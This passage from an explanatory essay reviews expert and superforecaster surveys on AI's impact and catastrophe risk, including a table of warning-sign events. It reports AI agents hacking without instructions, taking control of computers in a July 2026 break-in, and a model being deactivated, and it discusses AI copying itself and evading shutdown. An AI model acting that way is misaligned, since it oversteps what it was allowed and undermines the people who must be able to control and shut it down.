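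Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts on AI's importance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) launched monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question comes close to asking directly for a reference class. Respondents predict where AI will be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

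In the nine months to spring 2026, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%, so both groups still thought AI's impact was more likely to resemble that of electricity than that of the arrival of humans. The scale measures how much AI will change society, so these forecasts don't show how dangerous either group expects AI to be.

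The experts and superforecasters had almost the same views on timing. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for a reasonable price. Assuming that this would happen, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

After publishing *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of a 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked forecasters to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, rather than to estimate the probability of rapid progress.

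In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of people by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by leaving less time to adapt, which supports the objection that resilience depends on speed. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale.

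A 10% chance of such a catastrophe is consistent with a much lower existential risk, or with a higher one if people were more likely to lose control without mass deaths.

### Which warning signs have appeared?

The 2023 project also looked for events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each of five events, the table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that it would happen, and of the chance of existential catastrophe if it did.

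| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
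| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

The second event has very probably happened. The question counted hacking without instructions as power-seeking, and OpenAI deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The concerned group had considered this event six times as likely as the sceptics did, so it supports the concerned group's view of how AI would behave. But by the sceptics' forecasts, it should raise the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe only to 0.20%.

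The mathematical event has also happened. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The sceptics had thought such a success more likely than the concerned group had, and neither group expected it to change the risk much.

The question that best reduced disagreement was whether AI would be found able to copy itself and evade shutdown. Some of the evidence appeared in July, when the agents took control of computers that nobody had given them. But they did not show that they could survive outside their developer's systems and evade deactivation there, and METR's October review still attributed the low risk mainly to models' limited capabilities. The first event in the table therefore remains unconfirmed.

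A clear answer to that question would be expected to close only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, one from each group, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned person would become much more worried and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they found nothing by 2030, the gap would shrink to about 19.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the institute's February summary, in which the institute expected AI to overtake top human forecasters within a few years but noted that people disputed what this would mean. Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters, argues that the summary left out much of the full report's nuance.

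No AI disaster has come close to the scale in the last row, where the second disaster had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. Participants were especially unsure what such disasters would imply. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if they happened was 37% after about ten minutes on the question, but 17% after about an hour on a similar version. One of them would have moved to 90% and another to 6%, perhaps because a disaster could show either that AI was out of control or that people still had time to respond.

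### Why being right about AI may not mean being right about survival

A forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how people will respond. Predicting existential catastrophe requires a view on AI's abilities, its goals, people's defences and their chance of recovery, and a mathematics score tests only the first. The superforecasters' 2022 forecast also depended on more than AI's abilities. Even assuming that AI could replace human labour by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, below the 2% that experts gave without that assumption.

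The sceptics' mistakes about AI should still make them less confident. If their low estimates depended on AI arriving slowly, faster progress removes part of their case, and they need to rely more on people's ability to control AI or recover from its attacks. They would be inconsistent if they kept the same estimate just because they had never relied on any one reason.

More forecasting questions will resolve in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accuracy about 2030 should count when judging forecasts for 2100. Questions about how institutions respond would test resilience more directly than questions about benchmark scores. For example, the median expert and superforecaster in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American government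 restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but this didn't count because the models had already been released.
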